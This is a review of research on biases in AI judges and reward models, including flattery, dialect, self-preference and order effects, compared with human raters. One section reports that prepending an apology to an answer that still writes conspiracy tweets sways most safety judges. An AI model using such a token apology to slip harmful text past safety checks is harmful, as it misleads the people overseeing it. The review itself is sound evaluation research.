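People tend to rate an assistant more highly when it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model more.

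But more flattery does not always please users more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective one and two sycophantic ones. Users rated the objective assistant 3.66 for respect on average, and the most sycophantic one 4.47. But the ordinary assistant had the highest averages for satisfaction (4.41) and trust (4.26), while the objective one scored 3.76 and 3.73. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), many users became sceptical of an assistant that complimented them and changed its position to match theirs. When an assistant adopted their views in a neutral tone, some took this for genuine support.

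Ratings of scripted answers show a similar limit. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated answers about conflicts at work and in private life. Ratings rose from critical answers to neutral or affirming ones, then fell for sycophantic ones, though less steeply in some of the scenarios about relationships. An even split between two versions of an answer may therefore depend on how strong the flattery is. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their rewriter not to be "over the top", but the example they print describes the user's question as insightful and the user as "absolutely right" to ask it.

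The datasets used in training also put raters in different roles. Chatbot Arena's voters are the users themselves, while hh-rlhf's crowd-workers chose answers as if they had written the requests. This might explain why Arena voters favoured agreement so strongly on invalid moral claims, since they may have been asking about their own quarrels. Their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. In hh-rlhf, where the crowd-workers were partly pretending to be the user, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

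A judge that learned from users' votes could therefore favour agreement more than onlookers do and still be copying people. Comparing it with onlookers would make an inherited bias look amplified. However, the more agreeable answer won only 59% of the decided votes in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, whereas the prompted judges favoured agreement 75–85% of the time. The voters saw ordinary answers, which may have differed only slightly in how much they agreed with the user, while the judges saw pairs written to differ. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the rater's role would require votes on the same pairs from the person who stated the opinion, an onlooker and a judge.

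## Are biases in judgments of harm and ethics shared with people?

Developers also use models to decide whether a text is offensive, which of two answers is safer, or what someone should do in a moral dilemma. Classifiers that flag offensive tweets give some of the best evidence that a model can learn a bias from human labels. In moral dilemmas, models show one human bias more strongly than people do, and another bias that people don't have. The evidence on refusals and apologies is weaker, because the studies don't compare how people and model judges react to the same items.

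### Dialect and offensive language

African American English is a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation, common among Black Americans but not limited to them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets that crowd-workers had labelled. A program used the words in each tweet to estimate how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the second.

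Part of the first correlation may come from how researchers gathered the tweets. They started by searching for 1,000 terms from a hate speech database, which can pick up tweets in which Black speakers use a reclaimed slur among friends.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier mostly reproduced the workers' labels, but flagged slightly more tweets in African American English as offensive than the workers had. The published accuracy and error rates imply that workers had labelled about 92% of the African American English tweets in the test set offensive, and that the classifier flagged about 94%. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, it wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English, but only 9.0% of those in wording more typical of white users. The 46.3% is a share of few tweets, so it makes the amplification look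 larger than it was.

In a collection of 56 million tweets that it was not trained on, the classifier gave those in African American English an average 38.7% chance of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. The researchers assumed, but did not test, that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

A further experiment showed that the workers' labels also depend on the instructions. Separate groups rated the same 1,351 tweets. Workers who saw only the text rated tweets in African American English as potentially offensive to someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

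The case for inheritance is strong here, because the classifiers learned what counts as offensive only from the workers' labels. The researchers didn't train a classifier on labels from workers who knew the dialect. If such a classifier were less biased, the case would be even stronger.

### Which raters object to the dialect?

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how raters' identities and beliefs affect their labels. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts and answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the African American English posts as racist. But the correlation was only 0.09, so the scale accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. None of the beliefs or identities in the study was significantly related to how offensive raters found these posts,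 and Black and white raters did not differ significantly.

In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative and traditionalist raters did consider posts in African American English more offensive. However, these posts could also contain swear words or slurs. Such raters had found swearing more offensive in the first study, so the dialect may not explain the whole difference.

Sap and colleagues also ran the 571 posts through Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity. On the African American English posts, its scores correlated slightly more with white raters' racism ratings than with Black raters', but the difference was only 0.08 and could be chance. The correlation differed more clearly, by 0.14, between raters who believed more strongly in a single correct form of English and those who believed in it less. These correlations show how closely the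 service's ranking of the posts matches each group's, but not whether it rates the dialect more harshly than people do.

Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, seems to judge African American English very harshly sometimes. Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that it scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

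### Can reward models' bias be traced to these raters?

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*, using 1,843 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better. They used fixed rules to rewrite the questions and answers in African American English. The models then picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

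Each model also scored two versions of the same answer. All 17 models gave the mainstream English version higher scores on average. The effect ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 on Cohen's d, which here is the average difference in scores divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

Poor rewriting may explain much of this. The spelling rules turned "information" into "infermation" and "upload" into "uploat" in some answers. "The result of 45 divided by 9 is 5" became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which no longer makes the answer clear. In an earlier test of the rules, students who spoke the dialect rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A reward model may mark down such text for the same reason that one tested by Reber and colleagues marked down a film review full of typing errors.

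The rewriting can also damage one answer more than the other. In the division example, the wrong answer was "22.5", which the rules left unchanged. One reward model switched to preferring it after the rewriting, perhaps because the correct answer had become hard to read. Long answers give the rules more chances to introduce errors, so a pair with a long correct answer and a short wrong one is no longer a fair test.

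The preference for mainstream English largely disappeared on text written by people. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts in African American English, mostly tweets, each paired with a human translation into mainstream English. Six models preferred the mainstream versions, nine preferred the African American English versions and two showed no significant preference. But these texts were not answers to questions, so they were unlike what reward models normally score. Also, the three models that most strongly preferred African American English were chat models with no scoring layer, so the researchers had to infer their scores from how much preference training had raised the probability of the text.

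On the rewritten benchmark, the reward models favoured answers in mainstream English even when the question was in African American English. For 13 of the 17 models, this preference was slightly weaker than for questions in mainstream English. Some users may share this preference. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English.

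Although human raters and reward models both penalise African American English, the models may not have learned this from the raters. Raters could have taught it only by rejecting answers in the dialect, and preference data contain few such answers. Mire and colleagues estimated how closely the public training data for 13 of their models resembled the dialect. The averages ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written African American English texts. The hate-speech collections, by contrast, contained many tweets in the dialect, and workers had labelled most of these offensive.

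Mire and colleagues suggest that the lack of African American English in preference data could partly explain the lower accuracy. If so, the problem would come from missing data rather than from raters' preferences, and it would not count as inherited. The raters in the hate-speech studies also judged whether tweets were offensive, while reward models score how good an answer is. No people rated the rewritten answers, so there is not yet any evidence that people and reward models share the bias or that one caused the other.

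### Refusals

When a chat model declines a request on ethical grounds, the user may be annoyed and vote for the other answer. A model judge that has learned to refuse such requests might rate the refusal highly. If so, judges would have a preference that users don't share.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, users generally preferred refusals with an explanation and an alternative over refusals with neither. Language-model judges may or may not share this preference.

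More recent work shows that a judge can recognise different kinds of refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to classify 3,200 responses and found that most of the chat models it tested justify their refusals on ethical grounds. On 100 responses that people had also labelled, agreement between the judge and the people was moderate to high. But a judge and a person can agree that an answer is an ethical refusal and still disagree about whether it is good.

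Neither study collected votes from people and judges on the same refusals. A fair comparison would show both groups the same refusal beside the same helpful answer and ask them the same question. If users choose the answer they prefer while judges choose the safer one, their votes will differ even if they hold the same values. The choice of human raters would also matter, as it does for flattery, because an onlooker has less reason than the user to resent a refusal.

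### Apologies without refusals

Refusals often begin with an apology, and many safety judges favour an apology even when no refusal follows. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) took 4,606 answers to prompts about five kinds of harmful content, including misinformation and self-harm. They added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of an answer without changing the rest. In their example, the model apologises and then writes the tweets the user requested, which promote the conspiracy theory that aircraft spray the public with chemicals.

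The researchers gave the altered answers to 11 judges in two tests. In the first, a judge saw the same answer with and without the apology and either chose the safer one or called a tie. The score in the table is the percentage of votes for the apologetic version minus the percentage for the original. In the second test, the judges compared answers from different chat models, and the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of them. The third column gives the resulting change in that model's win rate, in percentage points. The last column shows how often each judge agreed with people on the unaltered pairs.

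| Judge | Same answer, with and without apology | Change in win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | 70% |
| Mistral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 68% |
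| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the apologetic version of the same answer. The effect was much smaller in the second test, where the answers also differed in substance, but it was still large enough to change which of two similar chat models looked safer. Random variation can't explain the effect, because when the researchers repeated the evaluation unchanged, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes but the win rates moved by only 0.5 points.

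The prompt may have exaggerated the effect of apologies relative to other cues. It included a worked example that treated a plain answer and a wordier version of it as a tie, but no similar example for apologies. This could be one reason padding had much less effect on the judges in the first test, with scores between −25 and +8.

People voted only on the original pairs, so the study can't show whether the apology would sway them too. A careful reader would notice that the harmful text is still there, but a hurried one might mistake the first sentence for a refusal and stop reading.

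The agreement figures also don't establish whether people share the judges' biases. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by apologies but tied for the lowest agreement with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a judge could agree with people just by picking answers that contain one. Different instructions may also have lowered every judge's agreement with people. When two answers were equally safe, human annotators were encouraged to choose the better one, while the judges were told to call a tie.

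The same correlation suggests how judges might have acquired the bias. If human raters voted for refusals, and refusals usually began with an apology, a model trained on those votes could have learned to favour the apology itself, even if the raters did not. Nobody has tested this explanation on these judges, and it would have to account for Command R, which gave apologetic answers lower scores.

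### Moral dilemmas

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for it by giving people and models the same dilemmas. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, while others set costs and benefits against a moral rule. An early version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers asked the models either to advise someone or to answer as a participant would.

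The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing and showed a stronger omission bias than the participants did. A second study, with 490 people, found the same difference. Since people also show omission bias, the models' bias is an amplified form of a human one.

The second study also found a bias that people did not have. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", regardless of whether that meant acting or not acting. Suppose you have hit a deer with your car, it is in pain, and a friend could put it down. The question could be "Should you ask your friend to do it?" or "Should you refrain from asking?" Someone who prefers inaction would answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. A model that leans towards "no" may answer "no" to both, and so recommend inaction in the first case and action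 in the second.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that these patterns held across different models, prompts and types of dilemma. *A moral Turing test* reports that the framing of a scenario shifts models' moral reasoning much as it shifts people's, and that the effect may be stronger in GPT-3.5.

Models can react to features of a question's format that people ignore, so giving both the same questions does not guarantee a fair comparison. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' verdicts. They concluded that some earlier claims about how far models agree with people on moral questions do not hold up. Asking a question in both its "yes" and "no" forms, as Cheung and colleagues did, helps separate a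 moral preference from a reaction to the wording.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, does not make this separation. It contains two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one version of the deer example, the friend will kill the deer only if asked, and the question is whether to ask. In the other, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" to both means doing nothing each time, although the deer is left to suffer in the first version and dies quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this pair of answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias. They count any other pair as consistent, because it leads to the same outcome for the deer in both versions.

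| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

"No" always means inaction in this design, so a model with no moral preference that answered "no" to everything would score 100% for omission bias. Most of the models that Cheung and colleagues tested leaned towards "no", so some of the omission bias in the table may be a reaction to the wording. Gemini's 22.7% could likewise reflect a habit of saying "yes". Adding versions of the questions in which "yes" means inaction would show how much of each figure is due to moral preference.

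The choice of dilemmas also raises the figures. Lee and colleagues got usable pairs of versions from 657 of 680 dilemmas, then kept those on which a model gave opposite answers when told to reason from different ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. Average omission bias was about 30% on the dilemmas they kept and about 17% on a random sample of the 657. No people answered the dilemmas, so the benchmark can't show whether the models are more biased than people.

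Omission bias varied with the model and the prompt. In each of the three model families with two sizes, the larger model had less of it. Asking models to reason first, or to state a moral principle before applying it, reduced the average bias. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then argue against it increased the average bias, perhaps because the first answer was often "no" and the later reasoning justified it.

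All these experiments asked models what someone should do, not how good another model's answer was, so they don't directly measure bias in a judge. But a judge that tends to say "no" could be too strict when asked "Is this answer acceptable?" and too lenient when asked "Is this answer harmful?" Asking which of two answers is better would avoid this particular problem.

### Which of these biases do people share?

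The table sorts the biases by how the models compare with people. None of the comparisons shows a reversed bias.

| Bias | Did people and models judge the same items? | Relation to people |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive-language classifiers against African American English | Yes | Shared, probably inherited |
| Reward models against African American English | No | Untested |
| Judges for or against ethical refusals | Not in the two studies described | Untested |
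| Safety judges in favour of apologies | Only without the added apology | Untested |
| Models in favour of inaction | Yes | Amplified |
| Models in favour of answering "no" | Yes | Absent in people |

The missing comparison would be easy to make for apologies, because the altered answers already exist and only need human votes. It would take more work for dialect, because speakers of African American English would first have to write natural versions of the benchmark answers, so that raters and reward models would react to the dialect rather than to mistakes in the rewriting.

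## Do self-preference and order effects have a human counterpart?

People who compare two chatbot answers have usually written neither, whereas a model judge may have written one. If the judge favours its own answer, we can't tell from ordinary raters' votes whether people would do the same in its position. A fair comparison needs different human raters, and the right choice of raters depends on why the judge favours its own text.

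Researchers disagree about why language-model judges seem to prefer their own writing. Some argue that judges recognise it. Others argue that judges favour any familiar text, whoever wrote it, or that most of the measured preference is ordinary error on questions that are hard for the judge.

### Do judges recognise their own writing?

Researchers who test for self-preference don't tell the judge which answer is its own. A language model also has no memory of earlier conversations unless someone puts them in the prompt, so it could recognise its writing only from the text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, gave early evidence that this recognition affects self-preference. They trained models on a small number of examples to pick out their own summaries, varying the training task so that some models became better at it than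 others. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was roughly linear. They checked several other explanations for the relation and concluded that none could account for it.

A judge that prefers its own summaries may be right, however, if they are better. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that the earlier work did not compare judges with people. They used votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs in which the judge had written one of the answers, and calculated

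Self-preference = P(judge picks its own | people picked it) − P(judge picks the other | people picked the other)

People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852, or 94.5%. They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118, or 42.5%. The difference between the two rates is 0.520, the highest of the eight models tested.

A person who had written neither answer could also get a high score, so this result may not reflect a strong bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 87.6% of these pairs. Suppose that in every pair, 87.6% of people would prefer GPT-4's answer. A second voter would then pick it 87.6% of the time, whatever the first voter had chosen. The second voter would agree with the first in 87.6% of the pairs where the first chose GPT-4's answer and in 12.4% of the pairs where the first chose the other answer. The difference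 between those rates gives a score of about 0.75.

In real pairs, one answer is sometimes clearly better, so a second voter would score less than that. Nobody can calculate how much less, because each Arena pair has only one vote. GPT-4's 0.520 therefore partly reflects how good its answers were. The same arithmetic gives a negative score to a model whose answers usually lose, which might explain why three of the eight models seemed to undervalue their own answers.

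### Do judges favour familiar text?

Wataoka and colleagues suspected that familiarity, not authorship, was the cause. They measured it with perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a given model. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. For a text of N tokens,

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

If a model typically gives each token in a text a probability of one in eight, the text's perplexity is 8. A model tends to generate tokens to which it gives high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for that model.

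The researchers grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two, then compared how often people and judges chose the first answer in each group. Of the six models for which they could do this, four favoured the lower-perplexity answer, the one more familiar to the judge, more strongly than people did. For most of the six, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. This suggests that self-preference is a by-product of favouring familiar text.

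The test of what causes self-preference leaves out GPT-4, the model with the largest measured self-preference, because its perplexities were not available. The researchers later added models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, which also reacted to perplexity more than people did. But the Arena data contained no human votes on these models' answers, so the extra test could not compare how they judged their own answers with how they judged other models' answers.

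One of the four models that strongly preferred familiar text, oasst-pythia-12b, had a negative self-preference score. The familiarity account predicts the opposite, unless people mostly rejected the model's answers and the score reflects the poor quality of those answers.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, looked for the same bias in ratings of single texts. They used summaries that 16 systems had written of 100 news articles, which experts and GPT-4 had each scored from 1 to 5 on four qualities. They estimated each summary's perplexity with an earlier OpenAI model. The table shows the average perplexity of the summaries that received a 2 and of those that received a 5.

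| Quality | GPT-4: scored 2 | GPT-4: scored 5 | Experts: scored 2 | Experts: scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 | 5.34 | 6.80 | 6.36 |
| Consistency with the article | 7.61 | 6.06 | 7.42 | 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 | 6.01 | 7.71 | 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 | 5.51 | 7.14 | 6.26 |

Experts and GPT-4 both gave higher scores to more predictable summaries. On coherence, the gap in predictability between low-scoring and high-scoring summaries was about six times as large for GPT-4 as for the experts. On fluency, the gap was nearly the same for both, perhaps because predictable wording is part of fluency.

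Some of the difference may come from how each rater used the scale. If GPT-4 gave a 5 to only a few outstanding summaries while the experts gave it to many, GPT-4's top-rated summaries would have lower average perplexity than the experts'.

GPT-4 gave higher scores to summaries of more predictable (lower-perplexity) articles, which is clearer evidence of a bias. For coherence, the articles' average perplexity fell from 8.32 for summaries it scored 2 to 6.51 for those it scored 5. For the experts' scores, the average barely changed, from 7.67 to 7.63. Predictable articles may be easier to summarise well, but then the experts should also have scored those summaries higher.

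### Poor judgement on hard questions

A judge that can't solve a mathematics problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it can't see the mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior and recorded how often it still preferred that answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and asked the judge to compare it with the same better answer.

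Excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54.1% chance of winning against correct ones, and other models' wrong answers about a 34% chance. Only the difference of 20.0 points can count as self-preference. Llama 3.2-3B gave its own wrong answers a 30.6% chance, but it gave other models' wrong answers a higher one.

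Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with this control. The table shows some of their results, including the three largest excesses. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Judge | Task | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
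| Llama 3.1-8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 30.6% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | −17.8 |

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and the researchers attribute the removed part to the judges' uncertainty. This figure matches the simple average of 50 combinations of judge and task, without the four that used news summaries. Some of the 50 reductions exceed 100% because the self-preference left after the control was negative. Counting each of those as 100% lowers the average only to about 85%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

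About half of the results remained statistically significant. The remaining preference was often strongest in larger models. On MMLU, for example, the excess rose steadily with size among the Qwen models, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. Developers tend to choose larger models as judges, so the average may understate the problem in practice.

The news summaries came from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose an inferior summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. This casts doubt on the idea that these judges favoured their own summaries without good reason, but it doesn't address the earlier results from training models to recognise their own writing.

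The negative figures could also result from how Roytburg and colleagues decided which summary was inferior. They used GPT-5, another OpenAI model, which may share some of GPT-4's biases. If so, the GPT-4 summaries that GPT-5 rated inferior would tend to be ones that GPT-4 also rated inferior. For open-ended tasks such as translation, the labels came from a panel of three other models. The researchers recommend using human labels in future.

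The control could also remove too much, because the matching rule, as described, does not exclude models from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge favours all Qwen answers, and some of the substitute answers come from other Qwen models, the subtraction hides part of that preference.

### Self-preference with a checklist

Some developers now give judges a checklist, or rubric, and ask for a yes or no on each item. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether this prevents self-preference. Twelve models judged their own outputs and one another's. On LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks used, the models judged whether a program passes particular tests, and running the program gives the true answers.

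The researchers measured how often each judge wrongly marked an item as passed when the output had failed it. They divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for outputs from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the twelve judges. It was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for the open model GPT-oss-120B, and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio should be interpreted cautiously because its verdicts were right 97% of the time. A judge that rarely passes other models' failures can have a very high ratio after wrongly passing a modest number of its own.

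GPT-5's own failures may also have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing programs that the twelve judges found about equally hard to assess. GPT-5's ratio fell but remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and it was zero in the easiest group.

GPT-oss-120B judged GPT-5, the other OpenAI model in the test, even more leniently than itself, with a ratio of 8.95 for GPT-5's programs and 5.97 for its own. Recognising its own writing can't explain that difference. The two models might miss the same kinds of mistakes, or GPT-5's mistakes might be the hardest to detect.

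The researchers also tested the familiarity account on the nine open models by recalculating the ratio within the quarter of outputs most familiar to each judge. If familiarity were the whole cause, the ratio should have fallen to about 1. It was 1.03 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench result counts against the strongest version of the familiarity account, though not decisively, because even within that quarter a judge's own programs may have been more familiar to it than the others.

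To test the recognition account, they asked each judge whether it had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judge's own outputs that it recognised and 0.72 for those it did not. This agrees with Panickssery and colleagues, but the causation could be reversed. If a judge tends to claim authorship of programs it believes are correct, it will also "recognise" failed programs that it has mistaken for correct ones.

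The LiveCodeBench comparison showed that the judges' verdicts were wrong without involving any people. It therefore doesn't show whether human programmers would make the same error about their own code.

### Favouring related models

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether judges favour models from their own family, for example whether a Llama judge favours another Llama model over a Gemma model. The study used four open families, and no judge assessed its own text. Each family's judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, with the answers shown in both orders. If the winner changed with the order, each answer got half a vote.

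| Family that wrote the answer | Votes from its own family's judge | Average from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family got more votes from its own judge than from the others, by 6.7 points on average. This comparison has to be read across each row, with different judges voting on the same family. Comparing one judge's votes for its own family with its votes for the rest would mix up the judge's preference with the quality of the answers. By that method, the Qwen judge has a preference of 16 points and the Yi judge has none, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly.

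To check quality independently, Awuni and colleagues had researchers compare 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. After the study excluded a third annotator for poor-quality labels, the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs. Adding their verdicts to a regression barely changed the coefficient for the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382. The judges' preference for related models therefore doesn't seem to reflect a quality that people also see, although the annotators agreed only moderately and may have missed smaller differences.

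Familiarity explains more of the judges' preference for their own family. Based on the first 400 characters, the judges typically gave each token a probability of about 50% in text from their own family and 25% in text from others. When the researchers added this measure to the regression, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, leaving a small but significant effect. They warn that the 61% is not the share of the effect that familiarity causes. Similar training data could make two models write alike and also value the same qualities, in which case familiarity would accompany the preference without causing it.

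### Which people would make a fair comparison?

If judges recognise their own writing, the human counterpart is an author who rates her own work with the names removed. Most studies that compare judges with people use human raters who didn't write the work. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback on students' answers to programming questions, and three researchers and a language model scored all of it. The model gave its own feedback higher scores than the researchers did, which Chen and colleagues describe as self-preference.

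The researchers had written none of the feedback, so their ratings can't show how people rate their own work. The teaching assistants' ratings could have shown this if each assistant had scored a mixed, unlabelled set that included their own messages. Any extra generosity towards their own work could then have been compared with the model's. The comparison would also need each rater's scores for everyone else's feedback, because a lenient rater gives high scores to everything. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 rated feedback written by GPT-3.5 more generously than experts did.

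Even then, a teaching assistant would remember what she wrote, unlike a model judge. She might defend it out of pride or because of the effort it took. Psychologists have found that people value objects more when they assembled them themselves, but that effect depends on knowing who did the work. A closer match would be authors rating texts they wrote long ago and have forgotten. They might still prefer their own because they wrote each sentence the way they thought best.

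The familiarity account has a better-established human counterpart. Stureborg and colleagues connect GPT-4's preference for predictable text with the psychologist Robert Zajonc's 1968 finding that people come to like things just by encountering them repeatedly. Psychologists have also found that people tend to judge statements more favourably when they are easy to process. Neither effect requires people to have created what they are judging or to recognise its author.

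The experts' ratings of summaries suggest that people share judges' preference for predictable text, though that preference may not be a bias. Whether judges amplify it is harder to tell, because the studies measured how familiar each text was to a language model, then tested how people's judgments varied with that same measure. A nurse and an engineer voting in Chatbot Arena will be used to different kinds of writing, and Vicuna's perplexity won't match what is familiar to either of them. Even if people and judges all favoured what was familiar to them to the same degree, a judge would therefore react more strongly than people to its own perplexity.

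A fair test would measure familiarity separately for each person, perhaps by reading speed, and then compare how strongly people and models react to it. It would also need to separate familiar text from simple text. Dekoninck and colleagues found that easier reading raised people's ratings but slightly lowered a model judge's, so the text that people find easy may not be the text that a model finds most predictable.

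Preference for related models resembles in-group favouritism, people's tendency to treat members of their own group better than outsiders. Experiments have produced this tendency even in arbitrarily formed groups, but the participants knew who belonged to which group. The judges tested by Awuni and colleagues had no labels. When Haverals and Martin labelled literary passages as human or AI, the models favoured those labelled human, whereas in-group favouritism would predict a preference for those labelled AI.

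A better analogy might be two teachers who trained at the same college and mark each other's pupils. Both may favour essays structured the way the college taught, without knowing or caring where the pupils' teacher trained. Their apparent loyalty would then come from shared habits, as the large role of familiarity in the family results would suggest.

The self-preference that Roytburg and colleagues attribute to uncertainty has the most ordinary human counterpart. They compare the judge to a student taking a multiple-choice test on questions she can't answer unaided. She will often choose a wrong answer, and it may make little difference whether she would have written that answer herself.

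None of these accounts allows raters to pass on self-preference as directly as they could pass on a liking for bullets. A worker who labels two answers by chat models has no answer of her own to favour, so her choices can't teach a reward model to favour its own text. Her choices can still teach it to favour a style. If a company trains a chat model to write in that style and then uses it as a judge, the model may favour its own answers because they have the style the workers liked.

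### Does it matter which answer comes first?

Order effects are easier to compare, because people and judges can see the same two answers in either order. In the Polyrating study by Dekoninck and colleagues, the favoured position added 2.7 points to an answer's rating with human voters and 37.5 with a model judge. On the standard Elo scale used in chess, that raises an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to 50.4% with people and to 55.4% with the judge. The human effect is barely distinguishable from zero. People and the judge rated different answers, but only an unusual difference between the two sets would produce a gap this large.

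Soumik found almost no order effect in five newer judges. Given two identical answers, they favoured the first by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing it, a difference of two votes in 50 pairs. But the judges could call a tie, and identical texts are easy to recognise as equally good, so the test is weaker evidence about close choices between different answers.

In the family study by Awuni and colleagues, the answers did differ, and order mattered a great deal. The judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. In 55.4% of pairs, they picked a different winner when the order changed. Random inconsistency alone can't easily explain so many reversals. Suppose a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p each time, regardless of order. The chance that its two verdicts differ is

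2p(1 − p)

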